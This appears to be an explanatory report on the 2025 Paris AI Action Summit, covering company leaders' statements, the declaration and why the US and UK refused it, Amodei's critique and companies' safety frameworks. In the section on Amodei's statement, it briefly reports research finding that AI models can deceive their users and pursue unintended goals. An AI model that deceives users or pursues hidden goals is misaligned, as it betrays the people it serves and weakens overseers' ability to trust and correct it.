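Altman was harsher in interviews. Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Musk’s bid an attempt to ‘slow us down’* quotes him as saying that Musk's whole life came "from a position of insecurity" and that he didn't think Musk was "a happy person". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, dismissed Musk as a competitor who had "struggled to keep up with the technology". Altman was more careful when Sky News asked whether the bid could obstruct the restructuring. He said that the board would decide and that the nonprofit would continue as "a very, very strong thing".

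OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February 2025. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider its mission as well as its profits. The nonprofit kept control of the corporation and a stake of about 26%.

### What governments wanted from OpenAI

Altman told Axios that the Paris summit had "very different energy" from the meetings at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. He said people were excited and were thinking that "maybe we can figure out how to make this technology safe". Altman was suggesting that people had become more confident about safety, whereas Vance had asked them to pay less attention to it. Excitement about a technology is poor evidence that it is safe, and Altman offered no technical reason for the confidence.

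OpenAI executives said that in private meetings, government leaders talked more about getting huge data centres built in their countries than about safety. This is plausible, since France had just announced its investment total and the EU announced a €200 billion initiative that Tuesday. But the executives were not neutral, because OpenAI was one of the companies behind Stargate and in May 2025 launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help other governments build data centres.

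Lehane had already given the sales pitch at a briefing in Paris on the Tuesday. In *OpenAI pivots to provider of ‘democratic AI’ in face of ‘autocratic AI’*, Hersey (2025) reports him saying that only the United States and "the CCP-led China" could build AI at scale, and that one of them would lay "the global rails of AI", which would be either democratic or autocratic. He thought computing power would decide the contest, because China already had plenty of data and energy. He also praised Vance's speech for capturing the idea that productivity leads to prosperity and then to freedom.

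OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT for American government agencies in January. It had not yet decided how to offer such services abroad, but a spokesperson expected it to start with close partners such as NATO members. Ronnie Chatterji, the company's chief economist, added that governments would also have to train their workers.

Lehane's division of the world excluded European developers, which was an odd message for a Paris audience that week. It also made buying from OpenAI sound like a defence of democracy. A government worried about depending on China could reasonably also worry about depending on one American company, particularly after hearing Vance.

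### The rest of the day

Chappaz took nearly the opposite view from Lehane. She told founders at Station F that AI could not stay "in the hands of only a handful of countries" and that France was relying on them to build companies there. Macron had made the same case, saying in remarks quoted by The National (2025) that if Europe let the Americans and the Chinese be the only champions, it might have "the best rules in the world" but nothing to regulate.

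Macron took the stage at Station F before Altman. Arthur Mensch and Clément Delangue stood behind him, along with Eléonore Crespo of the business-planning company Pigment and Florian Douetteau of the data company Dataiku. "We have everything we need here to succeed in AI," Macron told the crowd. French companies already depended closely on American ones. In a statement the previous Friday, for example, OpenAI had named Pigment as a partner that used OpenAI's models to compete abroad.

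Yann LeCun of Meta spoke straight after Altman, who had just told the Business Day audience that AGI was the whole point of his company. The two exchanged a few words as they passed. The first-hand accounts of the day do not report what LeCun said on stage. The Finnish research institute HIIT lists him among the speakers at that week's scientific conference at the Institut Polytechnique. There he rejected the term AGI and said that human intelligence is "quite specialized", according to HEC Paris.

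Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face called ambition one of the limits on European companies. He said founders should tell themselves "I am building a global company" rather than think of themselves as building a French startup. Hugging Face grew at Station F and then set up its main headquarters in New York. Antoine Blondeau, a French venture capitalist, urged the same audience to consider European stock markets before the Nasdaq, although his firm is based in San Francisco.

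Most of the programme was more practical. The organisers' aims, set out in La French Tech's press release, included business meetings that would lead to contracts and investment in startups. Several sessions were on the schedule around midday:

- dotConferences' *dotAI* advertised demonstrations of 10 to 15 minutes for engineers, including one by Katia Gil Guzman of OpenAI.
- Julie Huguet, who directed the Mission French Tech, was to discuss the stages of building AI, from collecting data to selling products, with companies such as the quantum-computing firm Pasqal and the cloud provider Scaleway.
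- Véronique Torner, president of Numeum, was to speak with Patrick Martin, head of the employers' federation MEDEF, about what they had learned from a tour of French regions on AI in industry. Numeum (2025) also planned a round table with technology trade bodies from Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany.

Axios wrote that the day, which drew about 4,000 people, had more in common with TechCrunch Disrupt, a large startup conference, than with the earlier safety summits. Vance's speech and the American and British refusal to sign the declaration did little to reduce the enthusiasm.

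The party began at 8 p.m., with OpenAI and Hugging Face among the hosts. Station F's *AI ACTION SUMMIT PARTY* (2025) had advertised drinks, music and possibly llamas, robots or dancing dinosaurs. The party was invitation-only, but James, in *AI Action Summit Recap*, found several thousand people queuing outside and met founders from France, Canada and the United Kingdom among them. Station F later announced a formal partnership with OpenAI to give startups on the campus privileged access to OpenAI's technology.

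## The declaration and how the companies responded

### What the signatories agreed

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is fewer than a thousand words long and covers only civil uses of AI. Its signatories affirmed six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to narrow digital divides
- keeping AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
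- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
- encouraging uses of AI that improve work and labour markets
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

A few of these came with a project. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, launched a platform to support "public interest AI", such as shared data, open models and technical help for countries that lack them. The signatories welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and saw a need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They attached no measure to the phrase on market concentration, which shares a line with "driving industrial recovery and development".

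The declaration covers safety in one short paragraph. The signatories praise the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. They do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. At Bletchley Park, governments had warned of substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from AI that escapes human control. In Seoul, they had agreed to identify the levels at which risks from frontier AI would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft of the declaration dated 30 January, pointed out that these thresholds were missing.

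The final text is almost word for word the same as that draft. The EU's governments had approved it by 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The speeches in Paris therefore had almost no influence on it. The Council filed the declaration as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"), and the text contains no deadlines, penalties or duties for companies.

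### Why the counts of signatories differ

The Élysée's press copy, dated 11 February, lists 58 states but includes Estonia twice, so the real total is 57. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada removes the duplicate and adds Cambodia, which brings the total back to 58, the figure in The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The Canadian list then adds the European Union and the African Union Commission, making 60, which probably explains the "60 countries" in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, and neither list accounts for the extra one.

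Cambodia may have signed late. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the Élysée said on the afternoon of 11 February that more countries might sign in the following hours.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and a better answer to "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the same reasons in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with. His comment is consistent with the government's explanation, because the government was objecting to what the declaration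 left out, including national security.

Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington, but Downing Street denied it. *The Paris AI Summit*, an essay by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green for Oxford's AI ethics blog, attributes the refusal partly to alignment with the United States. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with "our US partners". Britain may well have had both motives, and its public statements don't show how much each mattered.

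The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign, according to Agence Europe. CSIS says it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the Americans had insisted the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The draft already left out existential risk, and the final text kept the other two, so if the report is right, the hosts conceded neither to the Americans. Vance's attack on excessive regulation that morning cannot explain the refusal by itself, because the declaration doesn't regulate anything.

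### Hugging Face signed, and the others did not

Hugging Face is the only AI company on the Élysée's list. It appears after the states, with bodies such as the OECD, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the university Sciences Po. At least some organisations outside government could therefore sign, but it is not publicly known whether the hosts invited every company, approached a few or accepted those that asked.

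Seven technology companies took part in the working group on governance that Singh and Verdier co-chaired for seven months before the summit, according to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by Google, Microsoft and other technology companies, signed the declaration, but its signature does not commit those companies.

The main reports from the summit do not quote OpenAI, Google, Mistral or Microsoft commenting on the declaration. OpenAI released its statement before the signing and did not discuss the declaration in it. Pichai spoke on 10 February, and his tests for good policy were about regulation in general. This does not show whether the companies approved of the declaration. It was a statement by governments that the companies had not been asked to sign, so they had little reason to comment on it.

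Several companies did support projects close to the declaration's aims. Google was a core partner of Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI launched at the summit. Mensch and Delangue were among 11 industry figures who signed an open letter supporting the partnership, according to a Current AI press release (2025). The signatories asked for incentives to develop smaller, open models, Fortune (2025) reported. Mensch's and Delangue's companies both stood to gain, since Mistral makes open models and Hugging Face distributes them. Another 37 technology companies joined a coalition on AI and the environment, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

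### Dario Amodei's statement

Anthropic published Amodei's statement on 11 February, the day of the signing. He thanked the French government for bringing people together, then called for "greater focus and urgency". He ended by describing the summit as a "missed opportunity" that the next one should not repeat. He criticised the summit's agenda but never mentioned the declaration, although news reports often quoted him alongside criticism of it.

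Amodei's sense of urgency came from his forecast that AI systems would resemble a new country of highly intelligent people appearing on the world stage, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected this possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030", but gave no test for deciding when it had happened. Ó hÉigeartaigh interprets the phrase as AI that is better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

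He wanted three issues at the top of the next summit's agenda. One was that democracies should lead in AI and stop authoritarian countries from using it for "global military dominance". He thought governments were paying too little attention to the supply chain, meaning chips, the machines that make them and cybersecurity. This issue would have been very difficult to include in the declaration, because China was a signatory. It would also have suited Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers that need those chips.

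Another was security. Amodei warned that terrorists or other groups could use AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that powerful systems acting on their own could be dangerous. He cited the International AI Safety Report and Anthropic's research, which had found that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals unless developers train them very carefully.

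He welcomed the companies' voluntary safety plans but did not think they were enough. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about the plans and help measure the dangers, including through outside testers. Anthropic had published the first such plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, so a transparency rule would have required less new work from it than from companies with no plan. But outsiders could not check the companies' promises without such a rule.

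Lastly, Amodei wrote that a "country of geniuses" might cause the largest change to the labour market in human history, and that governments should start by measuring what was already happening. That week his company had released the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people use its Claude models for and whether the models assist with a task or take it over. Amodei wanted governments to do the same with their much greater resources, and eventually to make sure that everyone shared the gains. TechCrunch noted that he offered no concrete way of doing this.

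TechCrunch also contrasted Amodei's verdict with OpenAI's description of the summit as a "milestone". The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI was predicting how the summit would go and Amodei was looking back at it.

### The interview at the event with Dust

Amodei was more upbeat on stage at the developer event that Anthropic held in Paris with Dust, a French startup. TechCrunch's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns of 'race' to understand AI* reported his main point, that researchers had to learn how models work as quickly as companies made them more powerful. He thought it would be hard to slow the companies down. He expected a lot of progress within months in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

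According to All Global News's account of the conversation, Amodei argued that the testing discussed at Bletchley Park had not slowed the technology much and had helped Anthropic build better models. He also said he got frustrated when people talked only about risks, because hardly anyone described the benefits well. One benefit he cited was that a drug company had used Claude to cut the time for writing a clinical study report from twelve weeks to three days.

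Like Hassabis, he was sceptical about DeepSeek's costs. Anthropic had tested DeepSeek's V3 model in December and thought its price fitted the normal decline in costs across the industry. His concern was that a leading model had come from an authoritarian country. He also previewed Anthropic's plan to combine quick answers and slower step-by-step reasoning in a single model, which it released as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February.

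### Was the summit a missed opportunity?

Altman replied, in effect, that the enthusiasm in Paris might help people work out how to make AI safe. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, told Axios that "the right people are here from around the world", and that important conversations about safety were taking place even if the official results brought no tangible progress.

Finlay was right that the conversations happened, but many took place well away from the leaders. Organisations held their sessions on security threats and company safety plans in hotels around Paris, according to RUSI, and the International AI Safety Report was given a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh also writes that the opening speaker dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Bengio, who spent the week at side events, said on X that the summit had missed the chance to make leaders take major risks seriously.

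In the Oxford essay, Tasioulas and colleagues challenge Amodei differently, welcoming the shift away from "AI safety" rhetoric and existential threats towards human rights, sustainability and work. Yet they too called the summit a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI. In *Devoid of any meaning*, Davies (2025) reports that David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute thought the declaration neglected real-world harms and unequal access to computing, while Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected that it ignored security threats. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more", although she liked the energy observatory.

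These critics would have written very different declarations, so "missed opportunity" is a weak argument unless the critic says what the opportunity was. Amodei's case is weakest on work, because the planned job observatories were close to the monitoring he wanted. It is strongest on security, because governments had agreed in Seoul to propose risk thresholds before the French summit, and the declaration contained nothing on them.

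Amodei wanted his issues to dominate the next summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh shared his fears but thought that steering the series back to extreme risks would be a mistake, because he expected a crowded agenda to produce watered-down results. He preferred separate security talks between the countries with the most advanced AI, and thought the Americans would find these easier to accept.

### The companies' own deadline

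Sixteen companies had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, each agreeing to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks and which risks it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those limits. On 7 February 2025 the British government announced that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, MLex (2025) reported, bringing the total to twenty.

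METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows where the companies stood in March. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online list, fills in the gaps:

- **Published a framework (12):** Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and xAI, though xAI's was only a draft.
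- **Published something narrower (2):** IBM summarised its existing rules, and Samsung covered AI that runs on its devices.
- **Published nothing (6):** Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

Mistral, the host country's best-known AI company, therefore missed the deadline set for the Paris summit. In December 2025 it was still on METR's list of companies without a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight signatories had broken the promise, a number that matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures. Hugging Face, the only AI company to sign the declaration, had never signed the Seoul commitments.

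All the companies had promised to stop developing a model if necessary, but METR found conditions for doing so in only seven of the twelve published frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Under Google's framework, its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave the twelve low scores and criticised their vague commitments.

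CSIS observed that none of the companies presented its framework at the summit itself. They used the stage to show new products.

### New Delhi and Amodei's forecast

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 took up part of Amodei's list. It did the most on work, with skills and jobs among its themes and a voluntary commitment by AI companies to share anonymised data on how people use their systems, much as Anthropic does in its Economic Index. "Safe and trusted AI" was also a theme, but the summit did not oblige governments to enforce companies' safety plans. Alongside the main programme, India addressed the supply chain by joining Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chips and the materials for them.

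Amodei had repeated his demands for controls on chip exports to China and for transparency rules a few weeks earlier, in a 19,000-word essay in January 2026, according to Semafor. The month before the essay, Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, so American export policy was moving away from Amodei's position.

He had more success with transparency. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines for developers that break them.

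His forecast hardly changed. In the January essay he thought powerful AI could arrive in two years, around the end of 2027. *Country of geniuses in a data center* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he compared such AI to 50 million Nobel Prize winners and called it possibly the most serious national security threat in a century. In February, according to Fortune (2026), he told an interviewer that AI was like a tsunami "so close we can see it on the horizon" and that people were inventing reasons not to believe in it.

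In December 2026, Amodei's earlier date was still about a year away, and his later date was 2030. He gave no test for the forecast in his Paris statement, so people may disagree even in 2030 about whether it came true.
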